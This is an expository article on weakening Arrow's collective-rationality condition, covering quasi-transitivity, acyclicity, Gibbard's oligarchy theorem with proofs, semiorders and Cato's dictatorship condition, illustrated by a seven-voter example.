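# Weakening collective rationality in Arrow's theorem: quasi-transitivity, acyclicity and choice functions

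## Arrow's demand for a social ordering and the weaker demands that could replace it

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the field between economics and philosophy that studies how a group can get from its members' preferences to a common decision. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of conditions that each look modest. One of these conditions is that, whatever its members' preferences, the group must rank all the options from better to worse, as consistently as a single rational person would.

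From the 1960s on, economists and philosophers asked what a group could do if its preferences did not have to form an ordering. One weaker demand, quasi-transitivity, requires strict preference to be transitive but not indifference. Acyclicity is weaker still and requires only that strict preferences never form a cycle. A third approach drops the ranking and requires only that the group can make a defensible choice from any set of options it faces. These weaker demands admit rules that Arrow's theorem excludes, and most of the later theorems bear on whether any of those rules is worth having.

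### People, options and rules

Each person in a finite group ranks a fixed set of options, such as election candidates, public projects or ways of dividing income. Ties are allowed. The notation x R y means "x is at least as good as y". If x R y holds but y R x does not, the preference is strict, written x P y. If both hold, x and y tie, written x I y. Each person's ranking is complete, meaning that it covers every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that x R y and y R z together imply x R z. Arrow used only the order of the options because he saw no sensible way to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

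A collective choice rule takes one ranking from each person (the whole list is a profile) and returns one social preference relation. When economists write that society prefers x to y, they mean only that the rule's output has x above y. Arrow's conditions on such a rule, in the standard form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, are these:

- The rule returns an answer for every profile that could arise (unrestricted domain).
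- The answer is always a social ordering, that is, a complete and transitive relation, with transitivity covering ties as well.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society (weak Pareto).
- The social comparison of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y (independence).
- Nobody is a dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes society's whatever the others think (non-dictatorship).

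Arrow's theorem states that with at least three options, no collective choice rule for a finite group meets all five conditions. Unrestricted domain is more demanding than it looks, because the rule has to handle every possible profile of rankings. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so seven people can present 13 to the seventh power, or about 63 million, profiles.

Two of the conditions, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, are about power. A coalition is decisive if society strictly prefers one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. Weak Pareto means that the whole group is decisive, and a dictator is a decisive coalition of one. A veto-holder can stop society from strictly preferring y to x by strictly preferring x to y herself, but she may be unable to get x placed above y. Under majority rule with seven people, any four form a decisive coalition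 and nobody holds a veto.

Theorems in this area often use two properties beyond the five conditions above, and majority rule has both. A rule is neutral if it treats all options alike, so a rule that protects the status quo is not neutral. A rule is monotonic if extra support for an option never hurts that option.

### Seven people and a cycle

A profile from *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) makes a good running example. Two people rank x first, y second and z third. Two others rank them z, x, y, and the remaining three rank them y, z, x.

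If majorities decide each pair, society prefers x to y by 4 votes to 3, y to z by 5 to 2, and z to x by 5 to 2. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785, and they show that majority rule does not always produce an ordering.

That is majority rule's only failing by Arrow's standards. It works on every profile, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares each pair of options separately. The Borda count, a points rule, always produces an ordering but violates independence. It gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. In the example, y gets 8 points, z gets 7 and x gets 6. But if the three people who rank y, z, x move z to last place, x has 9 points to y's 8, even though nobody has changed how they rank x against y. Kretz and Puppe point out this violation in Borda rankings of the full set of options.

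So majority rule does not always produce an ordering, and the Borda count violates independence. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule must violate at least one of his conditions, so anyone who finds independence and the others compelling has a reason to reconsider the demand for an ordering.

### Why Arrow wanted an ordering

Arrow's original reason for requiring a social ordering was practical. He imagined a community that has to choose repeatedly among disarmament, cold war and hot war, on occasions when not all three may be available. On his account, a rational community ranks the options once, before it knows which it will face, and then chooses the highest-ranked one available. He took this idea from consumer theory, in which tastes stay fixed while prices and income change.

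The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow offered a different defence in the 1963 edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that if social preference is transitive, the group's final choice does not depend on the path taken to reach it. He did not develop the idea, but the example of the seven people shows what worried him, because whoever sets the order of their votes can make any of the three options win. If x faces y first, x wins and then loses to z. If y faces z first, y wins and then loses to x. If z faces x first, z wins and then loses to y.

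Both worries are reasonable, since a community wants to be ready for whatever set of options turns up and would rather not let the chairman decide. But it is not obvious that addressing either one requires a complete and transitive ranking. To find out how much each requires, we need to state the weaker conditions exactly.

### Weaker kinds of consistency

Transitivity applies to R, which includes ties, so if x ties with y and y ties with z, then x ties with z. Quasi-transitivity requires that if x P y and y P z, then x P z, but it does not require the same of ties. Acyclicity is weaker still. It rules out only cycles of strict preference, of any length, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, rules out any cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one.

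Transitivity implies quasi-transitivity. Suppose x P y and y P z. Transitivity gives x R z. If z R x also held, then combining it with x R y would give z R y, which contradicts y P z. So x P z. Quasi-transitivity implies acyclicity, because applying the transitivity of strict preference repeatedly around a cycle would make some option strictly better than itself, which is impossible.

Quasi-transitivity does not imply transitivity, and acyclicity does not imply quasi-transitivity. For the first claim, suppose x ties with y, y ties with z, and x is strictly above z. The relation is quasi-transitive because its only strict preference is x over z, but it is not transitive because the two ties would require x and z to tie. For the second, suppose x is strictly above y, y is strictly above z, and x ties with z. The relation is acyclic because strict preference does not form a cycle, but it is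 not quasi-transitive because that would require x to be strictly above z.

Suzumura consistency implies acyclicity, because a cycle of strict preferences is also a cycle of weak ones. Transitivity implies Suzumura consistency, because a chain of weak preferences from x down to z gives x R z, which rules out the z P x needed to close the cycle. For complete relations, Suzumura consistency and transitivity are equivalent. Suppose a complete and Suzumura-consistent relation has x R y and y R z. If x R z failed, completeness would give z P x, which would close a cycle containing a strict preference. So x R z holds. Suzumura consistency therefore differs from transitivity only when a group may leave some pairs of options uncompared.

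| Relation on x, y and z | Complete | Transitive | Quasi-transitive | Suzumura-consistent | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z ties with y, y ties with x, x over z | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| x over y, y over z, x ties with z | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| x over y, y over z, no comparison of x and z | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| x over y, y over z, z over x | yes | no | no | no | no |

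Ordinary voting rules can produce relations like these. Suppose the seven people require at least five votes for a strict social preference and treat anything closer as a tie. Then y is ranked above z and z above x, both by 5 to 2, while the 4 to 3 vote between x and y becomes a tie. This removes the majority cycle, and the resulting relation is acyclic but not quasi-transitive. It is the relation in the second row of the table, with the alternatives relabelled.

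### What it takes to have something to choose

A menu is the set of options available on a given occasion. An option on the menu is undefeated if society strictly prefers no other option on the menu to it. When social preference is complete, the undefeated options are exactly those that are at least as good as every other option on the menu, which is how Arrow defined the group's choice. The practical harm of a cycle is that it can leave no undefeated option, as happens when the seven people use majority rule to choose from the menu of x, y and z.

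Every finite menu has an undefeated option exactly when strict social preference is acyclic, meaning that it contains no circles. If there is a circle of strict preferences, each option in it loses to its neighbour, so the menu made up of those options has no undefeated option. Conversely, suppose some finite menu has no undefeated option. If we start at any option on it and keep moving to one that defeats the current option, we must eventually return to an option we have already visited, because the menu is finite. The steps between the two visits form a circle of strict preferences.

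The proof does not use completeness or transitivity, whether of ties or of strict preference. This is the main reason for thinking that Arrow asked too much, because his community wanted to be able to choose from any menu, and acyclicity is exactly the condition for that. Kretz and Puppe note that Arrow recognised that his assumption was strong and accepted that it would be enough for a group to be able to make collective choices.

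An acyclic social preference also gives the group a choice function, a rule that selects one or more acceptable options from every menu, because the group can accept whatever is undefeated. One can instead start with choice functions and leave out the preference relation. Consistency then depends on how choices from different menus are related.

The words "every" and "finite" both matter in the result. Kumabe and Mihara (2010), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, observe that a cyclic preference may still have an undefeated option on a particular menu. Suppose all seven people put a new option w above x, y and z. Then w is undefeated on the menu of four, and the cycle among the other three matters only if w is removed. They also observe that an infinite menu may have no undefeated option even when preference is acyclic. If there is an option for each whole number and larger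 is always better, the preference is fully transitive but there is no best option, so Arrow's stronger condition would not help either.

In Arrow's framework, people report their preferences before the menu is given. Kumabe and Mihara describe an alternative, perhaps closer to how groups really decide, in which a planner announces the menu and people then report their preferences over the options on it. Such a group needs an undefeated option on only that one menu, so even acyclicity may be more than it needs. How much consistency a group needs depends partly on how many different menus it expects to face with the same preferences.

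Acyclicity is not enough to settle Arrow's second worry, about the chairman, because the result can still depend on the order in which the group compares the alternatives. Under the rule that requires five votes, z defeats x, y defeats z, and x and y tie. When the group considers all three together, only y is undefeated. But if it compares y and z first, it eliminates z and then compares y with x. Those two tie, so x is also acceptable, since the group never compared it with z.

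In 1973 the economist Charles Plott worked out how to keep the order of votes from affecting a group's choice. He considered groups that split a menu into smaller sets, choose from each, and then choose again among the winners, and he asked when the final choice is the same for every way of splitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a complete and quasi-transitive social preference is enough. So a group can always choose something from a finite menu, and its choice can be independent of the order of votes, even if its ties are not transitive. A full ordering adds a stricter consistency between choices from different menus, which economists call the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Arrow proved in 1959 that requiring this axiom is equivalent to requiring an ordering. The added consistency may be worth having, but it is much harder to say what goes wrong for a group that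 lacks it.

### Ties that do not chain

Transitive ties also face a more direct objection, which doesn't depend on menus or votes. A diner may be unable to taste the difference between soup with no added salt and soup with one pinch, or between one pinch and two, and still taste the difference between none and two. If she likes salt, she strictly prefers two pinches to none but is indifferent between none and one and between one and two. Her indifference isn't transitive, yet she doesn't seem irrational. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a mathematical theory of semiorders, his name for preferences with a threshold below which differences don't matter.

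In 1969 Frederic Schick challenged Arrow's premise that rational social indifference is transitive. He accepted Arrow's proof that the five conditions clash when people's rankings are diverse enough, but argued that Arrow's premises are not admissible in general, and that nothing important follows from them in the special case where they are.

Holliday and Kelley (2022) show how much depends on that premise. In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, they prove that Arrow's conclusion still holds if social preference is incomplete, so long as strict preference is negatively transitive: if x is not above y, and y is not above z, then x is not above z. If we count every pair without a strict preference in the rule's output as a tie, the new relation is complete, and negative transitivity makes it transitive. Its strict preferences are unchanged, so Arrow's theorem applies and there is a dictator. So a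 rule that keeps Arrow's other conditions can avoid a dictator only if, for some profile, it puts x above z while some third option y is neither below x nor above z. The diner's preferences have this pattern, with two pinches as x, one pinch as y and none as z.

Still, the soup example is a less reliable guide to groups than it seems. Consider a couple who count one holiday as better than another only when both strictly prefer it. One ranks the holidays y, x, z and the other ranks them x, z, y. They agree that x is better than z but disagree about y against each of the others, so y ties with both. Like the diner's ties, these are not transitive. But the diner's ties come from differences too small to notice, while the couple's come from a standoff in which one puts y first and the other puts it last. Missing a pinch of salt does the diner no harm, but recording every standoff as a tie gives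 somebody in the group the power to create ties.

Allan Gibbard (2014) proved in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* that this power is unavoidable, because any rule that gives up transitive ties but keeps the rest of Arrow's conditions is an oligarchy. He wrote the paper in 1969 as a reply to Schick, but it wasn't published until 2014.

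## Quasi-transitivity and Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

In 1969 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described the Pareto extension rule, under which society strictly prefers x to y if and only if every member does, and all other pairs tie. The couple who count one holiday as better than another only when both prefer it are using this rule. Weak Pareto requires only that unanimity be sufficient for a strict social preference.

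The rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except that ties be transitive, so dropping that requirement allows a rule that Arrow's theorem excludes. The rule works on every profile and compares every pair, and its comparison of x and y depends only on how people rank those two. Nobody is a dictator, because one person with the opposite preference is enough to produce a tie. Strict social preference is transitive, since if everyone prefers x to y and everyone prefers y to z, then everyone prefers x to z.

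The seven people don't unanimously prefer any option to another, so all three options tie. The rule removes the majority cycle but doesn't help the group choose an option. It would be no more helpful if six of the seven ranked y first, as long as the seventh ranked it last.

The problem is even worse for questions of distribution. Suppose the seven have to divide 70 coins and each cares only about his own share. Giving everyone ten coins ties with giving all 70 to one person, because that person prefers to have them all. Every division ties with every other, since nobody can get more unless somebody else gets less.

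According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen used the rule only to show that quasi-transitivity is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, and he noted that people would not generally find it attractive. His example left open whether some better rule meets the same conditions.

### Gibbard's answer to Sen

Allan Gibbard settled the question by showing that every rule meeting the weakened conditions has the same basic defect as Sen's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, he did this in a term paper for a seminar that Sen taught at Harvard in 1968–69 with Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls. A. S. Guha found the theorem independently in 1972, as did Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein the same year and Bengt Hansson in 1976. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard also questioned whether a single social preference,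 fixed before anyone knows which options are available, should settle every choice.

Gibbard called the rules that remain "liberum veto oligarchies". The liberum veto let any single deputy in the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth end the session and cancel what it had passed.

Gibbard's theorem concerns a finite group with at least three options. Suppose a rule is defined for every preference profile, satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and always returns a complete and quasi-transitive social preference. Then the group contains exactly one oligarchy, meaning a decisive coalition whose members each have a veto.

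When all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, society does too, whatever everyone else prefers. When one oligarch strictly prefers x to y and another strictly prefers y to x, their vetoes rule out a strict social preference either way. Society must then be indifferent between x and y, because social preference is complete. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, and under Sen's rule the oligarchy includes everyone.

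Any coalition can be the oligarchy if society strictly prefers x to y exactly when all of its members do, with a tie otherwise. This rule meets Gibbard's conditions for the same reasons that Sen's does. Seven people form 127 coalitions, seven of which have a single member, so there are 120 possible oligarchies without a dictator. If the oligarchs are the two people who rank z, x, y, society also ranks the options z, x, y, even though the other five people prefer y to z.

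### Why there must be an oligarchy

The proof starts with a coalition that can force society's preference over a single pair of options and ends with a group whose members belong to every decisive coalition.

A coalition is decisive for x over y if society strictly prefers x to y whenever all the coalition's members do. A coalition that is decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs. Suppose a coalition is decisive for x over y, and let z be any third option. Consider a profile in which the coalition's members rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above z and places x anywhere. Society prefers x to y because the coalition is decisive for that pair, and y to z by weak Pareto, so by quasi-transitivity it prefers x to z.

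In this profile, people outside the coalition may rank x and z in any way. By independence, the social comparison of x and z depends only on how people rank those two. So society prefers x to z whenever all the coalition's members do, which makes the coalition decisive for x over z.

We can use a similar profile to replace x instead of y. The members now rank z above x and x above y, and everyone else puts z above x and places y anywhere. Society prefers z to x by weak Pareto and x to y because the coalition is decisive for x over y, so it prefers z to y. The coalition is therefore decisive for z over y.

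Since we can replace either option in a pair with a third, we can get from x over y to any other pair by repeated replacement. For example, we can reach y over x by going from x over y to x over z, then to y over z, then to y over x. So if a coalition on a town council can always force the library above the car park, it can force any option above any other.

This step uses weak Pareto, independence and quasi-transitivity. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, point out that acyclicity would be too weak here. It would stop society from preferring z to x in the first profile, but it would allow a tie, which gives the coalition no new power.

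**The overlap of two decisive coalitions is decisive.** Call the coalitions G and H. They must have a member in common, because otherwise all of G could prefer x to y while all of H preferred y to x, and society would have to prefer each to the other. Now consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | x, y, z |
| In G but not H | z, x, y |
| In H but not G | y, z, x |
| In neither | z, y, x |

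Society prefers x to y because everyone in G does, and y to z because everyone in H does. Quasi-transitivity then requires society to prefer x to z, although only the people in both G and H do.

In the profile, everyone outside the overlap opposes its members on x against z, but the overlap would also prevail against less opposition. Members of G outside H must rank x above y but can put z anywhere, members of H outside G must rank y above z but can put x anywhere, and people in neither coalition can have any ranking. Society therefore ranks x above z whenever everyone in the overlap does, however the others rank the two. Since decisiveness over one pair extends to all pairs, the overlap is decisive for every pair.

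The seven-person example is a case of this profile with nobody in the last row. G is the four people who prefer x to y, H is the five who prefer y to z, and their overlap is the two who rank x first, y second and z third. Both G and H are decisive under majority rule, so quasi-transitivity would require society to prefer x to z, as only those two people do. The other five prefer z to x, so majority rule ranks z above x, which produces the cycle.

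Requiring more votes does not solve the problem. Suppose any five of the seven people are decisive. Any three people are the overlap of two coalitions of five, so any three would also be decisive. But two coalitions of three can have no member in common, and then they cannot both be decisive. This is why the five-vote rule produced a relation that was acyclic but not quasi-transitive. A six-vote rule fails in the same way, since any five people are the overlap of two coalitions of six. Among rules that count votes and treat all seven people alike, only unanimity avoids this contradiction.

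**There is a smallest decisive coalition.** Weak Pareto makes the whole group decisive. Because the group is finite, some decisive coalition has the fewest members. Its overlap with any other decisive coalition is also decisive, so the overlap cannot have fewer members. The smallest coalition therefore lies inside every decisive coalition, and no other decisive coalition is the same size. Hansson's version of the theorem describes the whole family of decisive coalitions, which is a filter.

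**Each member of the smallest decisive coalition has a veto.** Suppose Ann is a member but has no veto. Then in some profile she strictly prefers x to y, but society strictly prefers y to x. Let K be the set of people who do not strictly prefer x to y in that profile, so Ann is not in K.

Now suppose everyone keeps their ranking of x against y and places a third option z somewhere below x. Society still prefers y to x, by independence, and it prefers x to z, by weak Pareto, so it prefers y to z. The members of K all prefer y to z, because they rank y at least as high as x. The people outside K rank x above both y and z and may rank y and z in any way. So K is decisive for y over z, and therefore for every pair.

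The overlap of K with the smallest decisive coalition must also be decisive. But it leaves Ann out, so it would be smaller than the smallest decisive coalition, which is impossible. Ann must therefore have a veto, and by the same argument so must every other member of that coalition.

There cannot be a second oligarchy. An oligarchy must be decisive, so a second one would contain the smallest decisive coalition and at least one more person. That person would need a veto, but the smallest coalition can overrule her whenever its members all disagree with her.

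Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a shorter proof that moves directly from the spread of decisiveness to the smallest decisive coalition. He shows that if one member of this coalition lacked a veto, the members who did not share her preference would form a smaller decisive coalition. The longer proof makes it easier to see why ordinary voting rules fail. A rule that makes many different coalitions decisive must also make their intersections decisive, and repeating this step leaves a group whose members belong to every decisive coalition.

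### What counts as a veto

The theorem guarantees an oligarch a veto only when they strictly prefer x to y. Finding x at least as good as y is not enough, because an oligarch who is indifferent between the two also meets that condition.

A second version of Sen's rule, based on the strong Pareto principle, shows why this matters. Under this principle, society strictly prefers x to y if everyone finds x at least as good as y and at least one person strictly prefers it. If the principle ranks neither option above the other, they tie. Suppose that six of the seven people want the window open and the seventh doesn't mind. The seventh person's indifference produces a tie under the original version of the rule, but under the second version society strictly prefers the window open.

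The strong version still satisfies all of Gibbard's conditions. Its strict preferences are transitive, because if nobody objects to x over y or to y over z, then nobody objects to x over z, and anyone who strictly prefers x to y or y to z also strictly prefers x to z. Everyone is still an oligarch, since the seventh person could produce a tie by wanting the window shut. But she is indifferent between an open window and a shut one, so she weakly prefers each to the other. If weak preference were enough for a veto, her indifference would stop society from preferring the open window. Under the strong version of Sen's rule society does prefer it, so the rule would be a counterexample to the theorem. Weymark therefore defines the veto by strict preference.

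The set of oligarchs does not fully determine a rule. If two oligarchs have opposite strict preferences between x and y, then x and y tie. If some oligarchs strictly prefer x and the rest are indifferent, Gibbard's theorem rules out a strict social preference for y but allows either a tie or a strict social preference for x. In that case, a rule can let people outside the oligarchy decide between those two results.

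Two further conditions, anonymity and strong Pareto, remove this freedom. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when people swap rankings. Under anonymity the oligarchy has to be the whole group, because a smaller one would give some people powers that others lack. Weymark uses this to prove Sen's 1970 theorem that if we add anonymity and replace weak Pareto with strong Pareto, the only rule left is the strong version of the Pareto extension rule.

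The proof has three cases. If anyone strictly prefers x to y, her veto guarantees that society ranks x at least as high as y. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, strong Pareto guarantees the same. Otherwise, everyone finds y at least as good as x and somebody strictly prefers it, so strong Pareto places y strictly above x. Any rule that meets the conditions therefore ranks every pair as Sen's rule does. Blair and Pollak (1982) also characterised the Pareto extension rule using acyclicity in place of quasi-transitivity.

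Any rule that yields quasi-transitive group preferences, meets Arrow's other conditions and treats all members alike must therefore give each member a veto, as Sen's rule does. Such rules can differ only in how they handle members who are indifferent.

### Why full transitivity leaves one person

Gibbard's theorem also gives a quick proof of Arrow's. Suppose the oligarchy has at least two members, Ann and Ben. Ann ranks the options in the order x, y, z, and Ben ranks them in the order z, x, y. Any other oligarchs have one of these two rankings.

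All the oligarchs prefer x to y, so society does too. Ann prefers both x and y to z, and Ben prefers z to both, so z ties with x and with y. If ties were transitive, x and y would also tie, but society strictly prefers x to y. A rule that has an oligarchy of two or more people and works on every profile therefore produces intransitive ties on at least one profile.

If social preference has to be fully transitive, then, the oligarchy has exactly one member, who is a dictator.

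Sen used a different argument in the expanded edition of his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. He first proved that a coalition decisive over one pair of alternatives is decisive over every pair, and then that any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that quasi-transitivity is enough for the first step, while the second needs full transitivity. He derives Gibbard's theorem from the first step alone, and then gets Arrow's theorem by requiring full transitivity, without using the second step.

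If the rule may not return ties, a single pair of options is enough to rule out a second veto-holder. *Arrovian juntas* observes that if two veto-holders disagreed about a pair, neither option would rank above the other, which a strict ranking does not allow.

Completeness also matters because it makes the rule declare a tie when Ann and Ben disagree. A rule that left z unranked against both x and y could rank x above y without violating transitivity. Weymark shows that such rules have oligarchies too.

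### Too few oligarchs or too many

Gibbard thought that no size of oligarchy was good. He wrote that "a liberum veto oligarchy is a terrible way to govern a large group" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins, 2016, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*). A small oligarchy is undemocratic because a few people can get their way against everybody else. The members of a large oligarchy will seldom agree, and whenever they don't, society has no preference.

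His objection to a small oligarchy is hard to answer, because two oligarchs are better than one dictator only in that they sometimes check each other. If two of the seven people are the oligarchs and both strictly prefer one option to another, the other five have no say on that pair. If the two strictly disagree, the options tie, even if the other five are unanimous. The five can affect the result, if at all, only when an oligarch is indifferent.

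How bad a large oligarchy is depends on how often its members agree. Suppose that each oligarch's preference between two options is decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. Two oligarchs then agree half the time, three a quarter of the time, and seven one time in 64. People's preferences are usually more alike than that, so suppose instead that each oligarch independently has a 95% chance of preferring x to y. Seven oligarchs then agree about 70% of the time and twenty about 36% of the time, but a hundred agree less than 1% of the time, so even a very popular proposal will nearly always tie with its rival.

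Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power equally and having few ties. Adding oligarchs makes the rule fairer but less informative. Each of Gibbard's two complaints is about one side of this trade-off. Weymark also notes that Blair and Pollak found a more general version of it for acyclic preferences.

"Deadlock" can be a misleading word for this result, because a group can still choose when options tie. Sen's rule always leaves at least one undefeated option on a finite menu, since its strict preferences never form a cycle, but it usually leaves too many. When all three options tie, the seven people still have to pick one, and whoever breaks the tie can choose any of them. Plott's result guarantees that, for any quasi-transitive preference, the order of votes cannot change which options are acceptable. But Arrow's worry about the chairman returns if the chairman chooses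 among those options.

Many groups deal with this by keeping the status quo unless everyone agrees to change it. This does produce deadlock in the ordinary sense. Unlike Sen's rule, it is not neutral, because one person can preserve the status quo but needs everyone else's consent to change it.

Duddy and Piggins offer a partial defence of large oligarchies. They find it unsatisfactory that a single dissenter turns near-unanimity into a tie, and they suggest letting social preference come in degrees between 0 and 1. Under what they call the proportional rule, the degree to which society prefers x to y depends on the proportion of people who do. For the seven people, the degrees would be 4/7 for x over y and 5/7 for both y over z and z over x. One dissenter can keep a degree below 1 but cannot reduce it to 0. Everyone is still an oligarch, but with only this weaker veto, which Duddy and Piggins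 think need not be undesirable.

Whether the veto is weak or strong depends on how we extend transitivity to degrees of preference. Suppose one person ranks the options z, x, y and another ranks them y, z, x. The first prefers x to y and the second prefers y to z, but neither prefers x to z. The proportional rule therefore violates any requirement that some degree of preference for x over y and some degree for y over z always yield some degree for x over z. Duddy and Piggins prove that a condition of this kind brings the strong veto back. Without it, weak vetoes are possible. Degrees also preserve information that is lost when all three pairs are declared ties, but someone still has to decide whether 5/7 is enough to settle the seven people's choice. Because the majorities run in a circle, a threshold of 4/7 would bring the cycle back.

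A better argument for unanimity concerns bodies with few members. If three partners own a restaurant and decide by majority rule, two who get on well can outvote the third on pay, hours and hiring year after year. James Buchanan had a similar worry about democracies, and in an essay that Econlib (2013) quotes, he said that a stable result under majority rule would permanently impose the majority's will on the minority. He welcomed majority cycles because they prevent this. His argument supports shifting majorities rather than unanimity, but the alliance against the third partner may last as long as the restaurant does, and a veto would protect her even then.

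Unanimity also gives the partners a reason to look for better options. In Arrow's framework the list of options is fixed, so a disagreement about x and y produces a tie, but real partners can add to the list. Suppose the restaurant closes on Sundays, two partners want to open, and the third wants the day with her children. Under majority rule, the two can open without accommodating her. If they need her consent, they have to find something she prefers to staying closed, such as opening on Sundays with a hired manager in her place. If all three prefer that plan to staying closed, nobody has a reason to veto it. This advantage may be the main reason small groups use unanimity, but it is outside the scope of a theorem about fixed options.

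This defence depends on there being few partners. Three people can discuss a plan over lunch, and a partner who holds out for a bigger share has to work with the others the next day. Among three hundred shareholders, finding a plan that suits everyone takes far longer, and any one shareholder can refuse to sign until the rest pay him. Even the three partners do not bargain as equals if one is happy to stay closed on Sundays, since she loses nothing when the talks fail.

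The defence also depends on the people with vetoes being the people affected by the decision. The restaurant's waiters, whose Sundays are also at stake, have no veto, and the partners' unanimous agreement does not protect them.

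## Semiorders and incomplete rankings

Quasi-transitivity allows ties to fall in almost any pattern. But the usual reason for tolerating intransitive ties, that small differences go unnoticed, justifies only the patterns that arise when differences below a threshold count as ties. If the group's ranking may have only those patterns, Gibbard's oligarchy has only one member, who is Arrow's dictator. One can also weaken Arrow's demand by keeping transitivity but letting society leave some pairs of options unranked.

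### Ties that come from a threshold

A semiorder is a relation that we can describe with a score for each option and one threshold. An option is strictly better than another if its score is higher by more than the threshold, and otherwise the two tie. Suppose the seven people use Borda points, which give y 8, z 7 and x 6, and treat a one-point lead as a tie. Then y is strictly better than x, and z ties with both. This rule has no dictator, but, like the Borda count, it violates independence.

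A semiorder cannot have x above y, y above z, and a fourth option w tied with all three. If the threshold is one point, x must be more than two points ahead of z, so w cannot be within one point of both x and z.

Interval orders are more permissive than semiorders. An interval order gives each option a range of scores, and one option is strictly better than another if its whole range lies above the other's. If x, y and z score exactly 9, 6 and 3 and w's range runs from 2 to 10, then w ties with all three. Every semiorder is an interval order, since we can let each option's range start at its score and extend upwards by the threshold.

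Quasi-transitivity allows x to be above y and z to be above w while x ties with w and z ties with y. Interval orders still exclude this pattern. If x is above y and z is above w, the bottom of x's range is higher than the top of y's, and the bottom of z's is higher than the top of w's. Whichever of x and z has the higher bottom must then be above both y and w, so the two ties cannot both hold.

Excluding that pattern is enough to make the rule dictatorial. An interval order is quasi-transitive, so a rule that always produces one and meets Arrow's other conditions has an oligarchy. Suppose Ann and Ben are both oligarchs. Ann ranks the options x, y, z, w, Ben ranks them z, w, x, y, and any other oligarch has one of these two rankings. All the oligarchs prefer x to y and z to w, so society does too. Ann and Ben disagree about x against w and about z against y, so society ties both pairs. This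 is the excluded pattern, so there can be only one oligarch, who is a dictator.

The argument uses four options, and the result is false with three. Any complete quasi-transitive relation on three options is a semiorder, so Sen's Pareto extension rule always produces a semiorder in that case. The seven people could therefore use the rule for x, y and z without having a dictator, but with a fourth option it would not always produce a semiorder.

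Julian Blau's *Semiorders and collective choice* (1979) and Blair and Pollak's *Collective rationality and dictatorship* (1979) proved the result for semiorders. Brown and Wilson had both asserted it earlier, but Brown gave no proof and Wilson's proof was wrong. Blair and Pollak note that the semiorder result refutes Sen's statement that Arrow's result depends crucially on full transitivity. They also claim that, in a sense, any rationality requirement stronger than quasi-transitivity implies dictatorship.

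The profile for Ann and Ben helps to explain why. A stronger requirement must forbid some quasi-transitive pattern of strict preferences and ties. If two rankings agree on exactly the strict preferences in that pattern, we can give one to Ann and the other to Ben, and the social preference will have the forbidden pattern. Two rankings are always enough for a pattern with five or fewer options. Some larger patterns need three or more, and a requirement that forbade only those would still permit an oligarchy of two.

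### When one person can break a tie

Gibbard complained that large oligarchies produce too many ties. One way to limit ties is to require positive responsiveness. Under this condition, if society finds x at least as good as y, and one person then moves x up relative to y while nobody else changes, society must strictly prefer x to y. Majority rule has this property because a single switch breaks an even split.

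Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that adding positive responsiveness to Gibbard's conditions also produces a dictator. The proof follows quickly from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose Ann and Ben are both oligarchs, Ann prefers x to y, and Ben prefers y to x. Society is then indifferent between x and y, whatever a third person, Cal, prefers. If Cal switches from preferring y to preferring x, positive responsiveness requires society to prefer x strictly, but Ben's veto prevents it.

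The proof requires at least three people. With only two, majority rule is the same as the strong version of Sen's rule. This rule is quasi-transitive and positively responsive, and neither person is a dictator.

Positive responsiveness is a demanding condition because it rules out treating a range of close votes as ties. Under a rule that requires five votes out of seven, x and y tie when three people prefer x and four prefer y. If one of the four switches, x leads by 4 to 3, but the options still tie, so the rule is not positively responsive. The condition suits a two-candidate election that has to produce a winner, but a group that gave up transitive ties to treat close results as ties has little reason to accept it.

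### How much transitivity a dictator needs

In 2018 the economist Susumu Cato identified exactly how much consistency produces a dictator when the other conditions hold. His condition, decisiveness coherence, requires society to strictly prefer x to z if it finds x at least as good as y and every member of some decisive coalition strictly prefers y to z. The same must hold if every member of such a coalition strictly prefers x to y and society finds y at least as good as z.

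Suppose a rule works on every profile, always returns a complete social preference, and satisfies weak Pareto and independence. Cato proved that the rule has a dictator if and only if it satisfies decisiveness coherence.

Every dictatorship satisfies the condition. The dictator belongs to every decisive coalition, since she could overrule any coalition that excluded her. Suppose society finds x at least as good as y, and a decisive coalition unanimously prefers y to z. Then the dictator must also find x at least as good as y, and she prefers y to z because she belongs to the coalition. Her ranking is transitive, so she strictly prefers x to z, and society follows her.

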